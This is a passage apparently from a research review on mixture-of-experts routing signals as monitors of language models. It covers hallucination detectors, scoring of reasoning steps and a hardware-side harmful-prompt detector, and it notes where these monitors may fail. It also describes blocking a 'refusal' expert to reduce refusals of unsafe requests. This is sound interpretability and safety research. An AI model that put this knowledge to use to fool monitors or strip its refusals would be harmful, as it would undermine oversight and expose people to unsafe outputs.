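Routing signals take little extra compute because the model already produces them. Yang and colleagues' detector needs no extra run of the model and can act before the model writes anything. Routing also provides information at every token, which can help locate a problem within an answer. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) adds up the router's probabilities for the experts it selects. This sum and two related measures tracked the quality of individual reasoning steps, often better than the model's confidence in its output. The quality scores came from other models that check reasoning, so some of the agreement could reflect shared errors.

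*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates whether each token is hallucinated. The classifier combines routing with attention and hidden states, so its accuracy alone can't show how much routing contributes. *RouteScan* (2026) infers how busy each expert is from the activity of the graphics processor, without access to the prompt or the answer. Its paired harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in risk-related keywords, so it may partly detect those words. Harmless prompts with the same keywords, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, would test this.

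Researchers can also test routing claims by intervening on the model without retraining it. If an expert handles refusals, blocking it should reduce refusals of unsafe requests, and favouring it should increase them. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) distinguishes the effects of the router's choice of experts from the effects of what those experts compute, and each needs its own intervention. The tests should also measure unrelated abilities, because *RouterInterp* found that a single expert often handles many topics.
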